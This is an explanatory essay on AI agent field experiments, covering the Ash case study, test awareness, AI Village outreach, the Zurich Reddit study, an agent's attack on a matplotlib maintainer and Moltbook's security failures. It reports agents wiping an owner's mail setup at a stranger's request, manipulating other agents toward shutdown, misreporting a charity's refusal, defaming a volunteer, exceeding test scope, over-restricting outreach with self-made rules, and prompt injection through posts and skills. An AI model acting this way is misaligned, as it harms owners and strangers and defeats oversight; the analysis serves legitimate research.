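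In one case, Natalie Shapira, the study's lead author, asked the agent Ash to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, although she was not its owner. It then announced in a Discord channel that it would reply silently by email, so anyone reading the channel could tell that there was something to hide. Shapira asked it to delete the email. Nobody had set up a tool for deleting emails, so Ash suggested some partial measures. When she kept pressing, Ash looked through its other tools, found that it could reset its entire local email setup, and offered this as the "nuclear" option. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked whether she was sure. Ash then carried out the reset and reported that the secret was gone.

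Ash had deleted the software on its own machine, but the mailbox was on Proton's servers, where its owner, Chris Wendler, could still see the email. The secret had survived, and Wendler had lost a mail setup that had taken a lot of work to install. "You broke my toy," he wrote. Ash asked for confirmation before doing something drastic, as a cautious agent should, but it asked the person making the demand rather than the owner, who would bear the loss.

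In the second case, the researcher Negev Taglicht took control of Ash more gradually. Taglicht suggested that they write a constitution together for the Discord server. They kept the text on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Ash saved a link to it in its memory file. Taglicht could still edit the text, and so could change Ash's standing instructions without its owner noticing.

Taglicht then added holidays to the constitution, including "Agents' Security Test Day", when Ash was supposed to talk other agents into shutting down. When Taglicht reminded it to read the constitution and act accordingly, Ash refused about half the time. Taglicht reworded the text after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and eventually got it to comply in every case. Ash sent Flux six manipulative emails. Taglicht also added a table of banned members with invented offenses, and Ash removed people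 from the server, including Shapira. Ash also shared the link with other agents without being told to, which could have brought them under Taglicht's influence as well.

The agents did resist some attacks. One refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, whether they came as coded text, an image or a fake system message. Ash would not forge the sender of an email, even after several attempts to present this as a harmless exercise, and Jarvis would not alter stored emails. When a researcher emailed Doug and Mira claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account, neither believed it. But their reasoning was poor, since they checked by asking the supposedly compromised account. Doug also warned Mira about a researcher's suspicious requests for files. Mira said it would stop complying, but the researchers found no lasting note of this in its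 memory.

These cases show that the failures are possible with real software and capable models. That was the researchers' aim, and one clear example is enough to achieve it. If an agent can destroy its owner's mail setup at a stranger's request, the owner should know this before connecting it to anything important.

The study provides almost no evidence of how often such failures happen, because the participants were experts looking for failures, they kept going until something worked, and the report does not document every failed attempt. Several people tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before someone found a method that worked, so the successful attack alone makes impersonation look easier than it was. Even the figure of about half in the constitution case is not a failure rate, because Taglicht changed the wording in response to each refusal.

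It is also unclear how far the cases apply to a more careful owner. An owner who followed OpenClaw's advice and didn't let outsiders chat with the agent would prevent most of them. But this would not stop prompt injections in emails, and some owners will surely ignore the advice, as the researchers did. A case study can also contain errors even when the researchers have detailed logs, as the corrected length of the Ash and Flux exchange shows. They published their Discord logs, so others can check.

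### What the separate machines left exposed

Despite the virtual machines, the agents could still reach people and companies through the services they had permission to use.

Email was the most obvious way for the agents to reach people outside the experiment. Even the harmless greeting task had some risk, because the agents had only names and sometimes failed to find the right address. An agent that guessed could easily have written to a stranger with the same name. The researchers corrected the agents through Discord.

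The false emergency came closer to causing real trouble. After the two weeks ended, Shapira posed as Ash's owner, told it that "Haman Harasha" was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed its whole contact list and other people, and tried to post the warning on Moltbook, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, participants started asking Shapira about the message. The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther, so the message defamed no living person. But a recipient who didn't recognize the name or know about the experiment might have been frightened. The researchers could have learned the same thing with a mail system that delivered only to people who had agreed to receive such messages.

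The experiment also ran on other companies' services, including Proton, Discord and GitHub, though the burden on them was probably tiny. For example, when a public archive of research papers was blocking downloads from cloud servers, Doug suggested that Mira try a different address on the same site, which worked. Downloading one paper uses little bandwidth, but if thousands of agents shared this workaround, the archive would have to handle the traffic it had tried to block.

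The participants had volunteered, but they were exposed too. The researchers protected them partly by using invented secrets. Jarvis's owner, "Daniel Varga", was a fictional graphic designer with a fictional bank account, so leaking his details harmed no one. But Ash's mailbox, the source of the 124 email records, contained real correspondence with people in the lab. Doug gave away its owner's private email address while refusing to set up a meeting with him.

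Ash's public post naming six researchers is a similar problem. One of them told the agent that the post felt like a violation of privacy. The complaint was also the start of an attack, so it is hard to tell how much of the distress was genuine. Still, the operator should ask participants separately whether the agent may publish their names, because agreeing to attack it does not imply consent to that.

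### Whether agents act differently in a test

A common objection to all these experiments is that a model may notice it is being tested and change its behavior. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) collects evidence that models do notice. By examining a model's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that it recognized a test in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of the tasks in a test of destructive behavior, compared with under 1% of real conversations with users. Models mention such suspicions less often. In one set of alignment tests, Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of transcripts.

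Vishwarupe and colleagues measure how test-like conditions change a model's behavior by taking how often it does something in those conditions and subtracting how often it does so in ordinary use. In their made-up example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the difference is minus 20 percentage points. It would therefore scheme in 25% of ordinary use, even though it appeared to meet a safety limit of 10%. Collecting more test results does not reveal the difference, because tests don't measure behavior in ordinary use. An average across both conditions can also hide it. A model that always does something in tests and never in ordinary use has the same average as one that does it half the time in both.

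An agent's suspicion that it is being tested undermines some claims more than others. A finding that something can happen still holds, at least under the conditions of the experiment. Whether or not Ash suspected a test, it wiped the mail setup, and Wendler had to reinstall it. A finding about how often something happens becomes weaker, and a finding that a risk is below some limit may be wrong. Reassuring results such as Claude's crime-free town and Mythos 5's 98% rate of truces therefore call for caution.

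Test awareness could also make agents look worse than they are. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a study of whether agents seek power and other means useful for many goals, warns that a model in a fictional situation may simply be playing along. This is a serious problem for Emergence World, which gives agents tools for punching each other and burning down buildings. A model might take these for moves in a game, so its setting fire to an imaginary library is weak evidence that it would delete a company's database. To avoid the problem, *Instrumental Choices* used ordinary work tasks and let the model work out the situation from files, logs and policies.

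Some evidence suggests that models are less likely to suspect a test when a task has many steps. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot. Among dangerous tasks with visible reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of cases when they gave a single answer and in 6% when they controlled the robot step by step. Most of the cases where a model suspected a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24% of those cases and in 39% of its others. But the more blatantly dangerous tasks may have caused both the suspicion and the caution, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, that the correct behavior might be to refuse, and that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and then it poured the liquid.

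*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other studies, in which the effect of recognizing a test differed in size and even direction between models. In one, adding or removing a model's stated suspicion that it was being tested had little effect on its answers. An agent that recognizes a test can still do harm. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the real systems of the company Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reconstruction of the incident, the agents had recognized that they were in a test, and one model decided that its task was artificial, which encouraged it to try methods outside its permitted scope.

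Researchers who favor isolated laboratories can reply that real tools restore much of the realism, and they are right about the realism of consequences. Ash's secret survived because the mail program and the mailbox were on different computers, a detail that someone writing a simulated inbox could easily have left out. Taglicht's attack worked because an ordinary website lets people edit a document after sharing it. Using real tools let the researchers find these problems without having to foresee them.

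Real tools do less to convince the model that it is not in a test. Doug and Mira both suggested that they might be in one when the false owner wrote to them, and Doug replied that it would not fall for a test. Any agent might become suspicious if twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to trick it. An agent at home mostly gets routine requests from its owner, and a laboratory can imitate this only by leaving its agents alone for long periods, which slows the research.

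Researchers can also recreate the conditions of a past failure in isolation, as Anthropic did with its conflicting programmers and *OpenAI-HuggingFace* did with the July incident. This gives them some reason to believe that the behavior occurs outside the laboratory, and lets them change one condition at a time without affecting anyone's systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants to fund better ways of using data from real deployments in this way. The method works only for failures that someone has noticed, and some of those will already have harmed people outside the experiment.

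## Field experiments that reach people who never agreed

Most people who deal with laboratory agents know about the experiment, but agents in field experiments also approach outsiders. One of the best-documented field experiments is AI Village, which the American nonprofit Sage has run in public since April 2025.

### AI Village

Each agent in the village has its own computer with internet access, a Google account for email and documents, and a place in a group chat. Most weeks Sage sets a new goal, such as raising money for charity, and then intervenes as little as possible, according to *How the AI Village works* by Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator. Anyone can watch the agents live or read the logs.

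Sage wants to see behavior that short tests miss. Shoshannah Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, describes the events as existence proofs, not controlled measurements. Usually only one copy of each model takes part, and it carries months of memories, so an odd habit could come from the model or from something that happened to that copy.

Willing humans contributed to some of the agents' best results in 2025. Viewers could at first write in the agents' group chat, and with their help the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and drew 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After Sage closed the chat to humans, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed. The experiment had no control condition, and Sage had to step in to keep the agents from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. Someone who signs up because of a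 false claim has not really consented, so an operator can't leave recruitment entirely to the agents.

By the autumn of 2025, the agents were competent enough to find and email strangers. Asked to reduce global poverty, they built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits and emailed charities about it. Asked to create a popular daily puzzle, they wrote to game journalists and podcasters. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them containing false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

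Heifer International, the only charity that answered, turned down the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" it. Dozens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, although Opus's own notes recorded the rejection. Heifer's staff had taken the time to send two refusals, and the agents then used the charity's name to promote the tool. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only seven emails, and they were truthful.

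On December 22, Sage told ten agents to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, but the message didn't limit whom the agents could contact. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the log on Sage's website, the agents mostly sent thank-you emails and counted each one as a completed act after checking that it had appeared in the Sent folder. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts and received one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. The log warns that an AI wrote the summary and may have made mistakes.

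That day Claude Opus 4.5 thanked three famous programmers within half an hour: Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. It found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the URL of a code contribution on GitHub, which reveals the author's email even if their profile hides it. Simon Willison reconstructed these steps from the project's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Van Rossum replied "Stop." Another programmer, Dan Abramov, asked Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people is not kindness.

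### Whether a person should approve each message

Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, thought only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time with an email, even an accurate one. This concerned him more than the agents' mistakes. He also objected to signing the emails with the model's name, because some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment.

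Binksmith replied that the agents needed email accounts because Sage wanted to see how they handled real tasks, such as running a shop or organizing an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but people had reacted more negatively than Sage expected. Tom Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that Binksmith also told critics that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals was "generally valuable and important". *My pitch for the AI Village*, an essay supporting the project, adds that the Village lets the public see how capable agents are becoming and how they break rules, but concedes that this could also feed the hype around AI.

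Sage could have acted sooner. It published its article about the 300 emails a month before setting the kindness goal, and Binksmith conceded that Sage should probably have changed the instructions during the poverty project. On December 26, Sage told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents started preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, which volunteers would have had to review. Sage banned those contributions 37 minutes after it banned the emails.

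Sage now requires agents to submit the recipient and text for approval before they contact a real person or post on a site meant for humans. The message has to offer substantial value to the recipient, because the agents often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents still don't need approval to answer people who wrote to them first or to contact AIs outside the village.

This is close to what Willison wanted, but it seems to depend on the agents obeying. When Sage refuses a request, the software tells the agent not to send the message. An agent with a full computer could open a free email account elsewhere, as Willison noted about the earlier ban. Tekofsky's review of 2025 gives some reason to worry, since it found that agents' habits overrode explicit instructions over time. OpenAI's models, for example, abandoned several assigned tasks to work on spreadsheets or infrastructure.

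Messages to other AIs can also burden people, since somebody presumably pays to run the sites that receive them. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the agents aimed most of a 2026 fundraiser at other agents, and that Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a blogging site for agents that has 37 writers.

Some newer models are too cautious about contacting people. The AI Village team reported in 2026 that the GPT-5.6 models were limiting their outreach more strictly than Sage had asked. One had filled its memory with rules against messaging anyone, although its goal was to reach out to other agents. This caution spares strangers unwanted messages, but Sage won't learn much about outreach from agents that avoid it.

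Approval matters most when the recipient can't ignore the message. In April 2026 the startup Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of nearly everything except making and serving the coffee (AP, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, 2026). Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". It also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

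Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, thought wasting the time of suppliers and the police was much worse than sending Pike an unwanted email. He argued that operators should keep a person in the loop for outbound actions that affect others. Although a café needs to deal with suppliers and officials, and human beginners also fill in forms badly, someone at Andon Labs could have compared the sketch with the street in a few minutes.

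### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

Human review did not protect the users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where 3.8 million members debate one another's opinions. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers reviewed the comments before posting to ensure that none were harmful or unethical.

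The researchers wanted to measure whether AI could change people's minds. According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, posing as people such as a sexual assault survivor and a domestic violence counselor. BGR reports that the models also tailored their arguments to users' Reddit histories. The researchers could count successes because forum members award a "delta" to comments that change their view.

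The draft paper reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that users had never raised concerns about AI authorship, according to iAfrica. The instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The result is striking but hard to interpret, because the overall figure does not separate the quality of the arguments from other advantages. An invented trauma might persuade people whoever writes it, and few human commenters study an opponent's history before replying. The researchers also decided not to publish, so people outside the team cannot easily examine the result.

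The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March. They said the study's importance to society justified breaking the forum's rules, which require people to disclose AI-generated posts, according to The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*. They also argued that the study could help online communities protect users from more malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication, discipline the researchers and apologize publicly. Reddit banned the researchers' accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

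The researchers said a university ethics committee had approved the study. In 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university said the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The committee later said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

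Checking each comment did not solve the problem, because the researchers were judging their own experiment and had already accepted the deception. Even if a comment from a supposed assault survivor is polite and well argued, the person who answers it is confiding in someone who doesn't exist. A human reviewer helps only if they also ask whether the recipient would have agreed to take part.

### An attack on a volunteer

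Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library for the programming language Python. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun offered the project a small performance improvement for an issue labeled as a good first task (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the request because the issue was reserved for humans. The agent then searched the internet for personal information about him and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the agent's post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

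The agent's owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called it a "social experiment", as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported. The owner said the aim was to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects without human intervention. The owner apologized and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared.

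An anonymous account of events is hard to check, and this one became public only after the attack had attracted wide attention. If it is true, the owner had a reasonable question but was not reading what the agent published. The owner took care to run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but not Shambaugh.

Media coverage then included quotes that an AI had invented for him, and he lost much of his privacy by coming forward, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. He had volunteered to maintain a charting library, but the experiment harmed him, and he did much of the work of documenting it.

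### What consent or approval would have cost

The thank-you emails did little harm, measured by the total time they took. If 300 people had each spent two minutes on one, they would have lost ten hours in total. But well-known people are likely to receive emails from many projects' agents. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails that agents had sent him, in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One agent said it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. It listed three things it was not allowed to do: borrow its operator's identity, forge documents or defeat identity checks, and claim to be human. None of these rules stopped it from writing to strangers. It is unclear whether anyone was studying the result.

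Losses of reputation and trust are harder to add up. Shambaugh can't make people forget the attack. Members of r/changemyview now have a reason to doubt strangers who describe painful experiences, and that doubt mostly hurts those who are telling the truth.

Most of what Sage learned from the emails did not depend on anyone receiving them. In the logs, the agents inflated Heifer's answer and treated sent messages as completed acts of kindness. Staff could have seen the same behavior by holding back the drafts and having a colleague play the charity that says no. Tekofsky's team also didn't need to involve strangers to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, where it found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to fabricate something and then did.

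If Sage had held back the emails, it would not have learned that people minded them more than it had expected. A reviewer who shared Sage's expectation might well have approved the note to Pike, which was polite and has drawn no complaints of inaccuracy. Sage's present rule, that a message must be of substantial value to the recipient, would probably have stopped the note.

Staff need about as long to read a message before it goes out as the recipient would. This seems fair, since the staff get the results. Reviewing messages becomes harder as a project grows. By late summer 2026 Sage was running 27 agents in the main village and 11 in a second one. People who have to approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading closely, so an operator in that position could allow fewer messages.

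A more serious scientific objection is that requiring approval interferes with the behavior under study, since an agent that has to ask permission may act differently from one that doesn't. Researchers who favor long, realistic experiments argue that these are the best way to understand how groups of agents will work in real organizations, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The operator could avoid making the agent ask by holding outgoing mail for review without telling it, though replies would then arrive late.

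Researchers can answer many questions using only people who have consented. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026) describes an evening event that the agents and a human organizer held in June 2026 for 15 people who had chosen to attend. When one guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents confidently misidentified it, one as a utility knife, one as a piece of cloth or a strap, and one as a blank white rectangle. The same guest told the agents that their event felt generic. But people who spend a Saturday night at an AI event probably like AI more than Pike does, and might have been delighted to get a thank-you note from an agent.

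The Zurich researchers also had alternatives. The forum's moderators pointed out in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on people who had not consented. A downloaded copy can't show whether AI accounts would go unnoticed in a live debate. To test that, the researchers could have recruited members who agreed that some commenters over the next few months might be AI. Those members would have been more suspicious than usual. Their failure to notice the AI accounts would have been a stronger finding, because people without a warning would presumably do no better, but if they had noticed, the researchers still wouldn't have known whether unwarned members would.

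MJ Rathbun's owner could have found a project willing to receive code from an agent, and could have read the agent's posts before publishing them. The attack on Shambaugh would then have been only an alarming draft, and the draft would have been equally good evidence of what the agent would write.

A few questions, such as how the public responds to an unexpected email from an AI, require people who don't know what is coming. Even then, the agents don't have to choose the recipients or send hundreds of messages. Researchers could approve a few dozen emails in advance, have an independent reviewer confirm that the risk is minimal, and explain the study to the recipients soon afterwards.

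## Open platforms where strangers connect their own machines

Sage ran the agents in AI Village, so it could change their instructions when they annoyed people with emails. The operator of an open platform such as Moltbook cannot do that, because other people run the agents. Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on January 28, 2026. The site looks like Reddit, but under its rules only AI agents may post, comment and vote, while humans watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw.

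An owner joined Moltbook by giving an agent a sign-up link. The agent read a file of instructions from the site, registered, and received a key that served as its password. The owner then confirmed the connection with a post on X. A second file contained instructions for adding Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, OpenClaw's scheduled check. At each check, the agent downloaded instructions from Moltbook, read new posts and could reply to them. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, by a researcher at a security company who joined the site posing as an agent, gives the interval between checks as four hours. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, from another security company, gives it as 30 minutes.

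### How many agents, and how many people

Moltbook reported 1,489,468 registered agents on January 31, according to Riegler and Gautam's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts the count above 1.5 million by February 2, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* puts it at about 2.8 million when Meta bought the site on March 10. On June 6 the site claimed 2,895,874 agents but described only 206,839 of them, about 7%, as human-verified.

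These figures count registrations, which were at first free and unlimited. One security researcher said he had registered 500,000 accounts himself, according to EMARKETER's *Inside Moltbook, where AI agents debate*. The security company Wiz gained access to the site's database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million agents, according to its report *Hacking Moltbook*. That is an average of 88 agents per owner, but a few owners with very many accounts could produce that average even if most had only one.

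Far fewer agents were active. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that 34,905 accounts wrote a post in the first 12 days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

Meta hired Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr and did not disclose what it paid for the site. In an internal message that TechRadar quotes, a Meta vice president gave the site's registry, which ties agents to human owners, as the reason for the purchase. Meta let existing users stay but indicated that this might be temporary, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Within days, the site had new terms of service, and owners had to verify themselves to get new keys for their agents. The site was still running in late 2026.

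Other sites have followed, and some are no stricter. In August, the writer Howard Rheingold (2026) pointed out a forum for agents called 1F916. It has no accounts or logins, and according to its front page, nothing stops human visitors from posting by hand.

### From a post to the owner's computer

Prompt injection was common on Moltbook from the start. Riegler and Gautam found instructions aimed at AI readers in 506 of the 19,802 posts (2.6%) they collected from the first three days. One account had written 60 posts, nearly all identical, that asked agents for votes and followers, and an attacker could ask for a password in the same way.

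Moltbook's instructions told agents to fetch the 15 newest posts at each check. If 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions, an agent would come across one about every third check. That is roughly two a day for an agent that checks every four hours, and 18 a day for one that checks every half hour. The 2.6% figure comes from a few chaotic days, so the later rate may have been higher or lower.

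Riegler and Gautam call the manipulation techniques effective, but they counted attempts, not how often agents obeyed. Tenable's researcher asked agents to run a command and to describe their computers, with "minimal success". The researcher did get some information, but saw no sign that attackers were taking over agents in bulk. Zenity Labs had more success with posts that encouraged agents to open a harmless link. In less than a week, it recorded visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. This is good evidence that many agents acted on a stranger's post, but weaker evidence that they would have given away a password, because agents open links routinely.

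*Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study based on passive monitoring, found that the most effective attacks were philosophical appeals to agents to liberate themselves. These appeals may be a greater danger than crude hidden commands, and a filter that looks for commands would probably miss them.

Malicious skills are a more direct danger. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent written instructions, and often code, for a new task. OpenClaw users share skills on a site called ClawHub. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitoring project OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills uploaded there within days. They posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and infected the user's computer, and one reached ClawHub's front page. According to TechRadar, Cisco's security team found a top-ranked skill that was sending users' data to an outside server. Owners may reasonably assume that somebody has checked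 a top-ranked skill. Attackers could also advertise on Moltbook, and Tenable reports that some of the skills and instructions promoted there contained malware.

Moltbook's own sign-up instructions were also a skill. The security company Snyk audited them in March 2026 and rated the risk as medium, according to skills.sh's *moltbook* (2026). Snyk warned that the skill instructed agents to act on content from strangers and to download and follow instruction files from the site while running. The operator, or anyone who broke into the server, could change those files at any time, so an owner who read the instructions before joining could not be sure that the agent would be following the same ones a week later.

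### The open database

Schlicht said publicly that he had written none of Moltbook's code and that AI had built the site from his ideas. The site stored its data in Supabase, a commercial database service. Its public web pages contained a database key, which is normal as long as the database has rules about what each visitor may read or change. Moltbook's database had no such rules, so anyone who found the key could read everything and rewrite posts.

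Wiz found the key within minutes by browsing the site as an ordinary visitor. The database held 1.5 million agent keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. The agent keys gave access only to Moltbook accounts, but some of the private conversations contained keys for other services, including OpenAI. One table also listed 29,631 people who had signed up for a planned product for developers, so people could lose their privacy without connecting an agent.

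The ability to change posts was probably worse than the leak. An outsider could have added malicious instructions to a post that thousands of agents were already reading. Okta's *Agents run amok* points out that an outsider with a stolen key could also have posted as a well-known agent, for instance to promote a fraudulent cryptocurrency.

Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on January 31, and the last fix was in place at 01:00, a little over three hours later. The site then went offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's key. Moltbook responded quickly, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the flaw independently, so attackers may have found it too.

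### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents seemed to found a religion, plan a secret language and call for the end of humanity. These posts would be important if agents had produced them without prompting, but anyone could post by sending the site a simple web request, and Tenable's researcher did so unnoticed. An owner could also dictate a post word for word to a real agent. In February the site introduced a puzzle that a language model can solve much faster than a person, but a person can have a model solve it.

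Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents from the people by timing. An agent that posts on its heartbeat should do so at regular intervals, whereas a person prompts it whenever they feel like it. For each account, Li calculated:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

If an account writes five posts with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, the average gap is 4 hours and the coefficient of variation is about 0.2. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous. If the gaps are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the coefficient is above 1, which Li treated as a sign of human influence. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

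The method has serious limits. It needs at least five posts from an account, so Li could classify only 9,838 of 55,932 accounts. It also measures regularity, not autonomy. The heartbeat file that Zenity Labs examined contained instructions for agents to post when they had something to share, and an agent that followed them would post irregularly without any human help. But a spammer's script that posts every half hour would look autonomous.

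Li's best supporting evidence comes from the 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were closely involved with those accounts, but an owner who reconnects an agent promptly may still let it write its own posts.

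Li's finding about the famous posts is more convincing because it does not depend on an exact percentage. Li traced six viral themes and found that none had begun with a clearly autonomous account. Four showed signs of human involvement, one came from the site's own design, and one was mixed. Similarly, Riegler said in *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, an article from his research institute, Simula, that somebody had instructed the most manipulative accounts to behave that way.

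Duplicate accounts distort the data further. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments before their share fell to 0.5%. According to TechIntelPro, a study by the security company 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that produced about 5,000 posts in one minute at their peak. A random sample of such posts may mostly reflect a few people's scripts.

The operator influenced the posts as well. Moltbook's instruction file suggested topics for agents' posts, and posts that matched the suggestions received 38 upvotes on average, compared with 8 for other posts. Some of what looked like a shared culture may therefore have come from that file, which every agent had read.

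Even simple measurements, such as the mood of agents' posts, depend on the method. Riegler and Gautam classified 66.6% of posts as positive and 19.1% as neutral, while Brach and colleagues classified 66.6% as neutral and 19.5% as positive. Brach and colleagues' collection covers a longer period, but the two teams also used different software.

### A rare view or a spectacle

One argument for studying Moltbook is that no laboratory has brought together so many agents with different owners, models, memories and instructions. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that many of them worked as personal assistants or programmers and visited the site on the side. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to upvotes, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. De Marzo and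 colleagues found several statistical patterns also seen in human forums, such as a small share of users producing most of the activity. Riegler argues that understanding how such a network develops requires collecting data from the beginning, which researchers cannot do if they wait for a better-run site.

Skeptics see much less interaction in the same data. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated in about 1% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% on human networks, according to Li. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, suggests that the activity is either a thin imitation of a human forum or a kind of social behavior very different from ours. Brach and colleagues call the site a harmless "slopocalypse", from "slop", slang for low-quality AI content. When they trained a language model further on Moltbook posts, its score on a truthfulness test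 fell from 36.6% to 18.7%, but training on the same number of Reddit posts lowered it almost as far, to 21.4%.

Moltbook's data is more useful for conclusions that don't depend on who wrote a post. A post telling agents to hand over their keys is dangerous whether a human or an agent wrote it, so Moltbook is a reasonable source on the attacks that agents face in public. Brach and colleagues also found keys, passwords and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets in public posts, which shows that credentials leak. Moltbook is a poor source on what agents do when left alone, because a person may have written or directed any given post. The patterns that Feng and colleagues describe fall in between, since an agent that chases upvotes on its own leaves much the same record as one whose owner told it to.

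The main objection to the site as an experiment is that participants who agreed to take part could not have known how it was actually being run. Owners who followed technology news had heard about prompt injection, and Willison publicly named Moltbook as his pick for "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster". But owners could not inspect the database settings, and even a cautious one might have assumed that a site with more than a million users had basic security.

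Moltbook was valuable to the researchers who studied it, but that does not excuse how it opened. A more careful site would also have produced better data. If Schlicht had limited each person to a few accounts, agents would have read less spam and researchers would have had fewer fake participants to remove. The site could also have asked OpenClaw to label each post as prompted by a heartbeat or by an owner's message. Some owners would have faked the label, but Li would not have had to rely on the timing of posts alone to tell the two apart.

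### What the operator owes

Someone who opens a site to strangers' agents should have another person test its security first. Wiz traced the breach to one database setting, so a competent reviewer could have found it in an afternoon. Schlicht could have arranged such a test without writing the code himself. Riegler and Gautam recommended further measures, including limits on how fast accounts can post, a filter for hidden instructions and automatic detection of duplicates. By the time Zenity Labs ran its test, the site limited posting and suspended accounts that posted repetitive text, but Zenity got around both measures by using several accounts and varying its text.

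An operator should also treat an instruction file that agents download as software running on other people's computers. Owners should be able to see what has changed and keep the old version until they have read the new one. This would make the site less convenient to run, because the operator could no longer change every agent's routine overnight. But nobody should be able to change how thousands of strangers' machines behave without the owners noticing.

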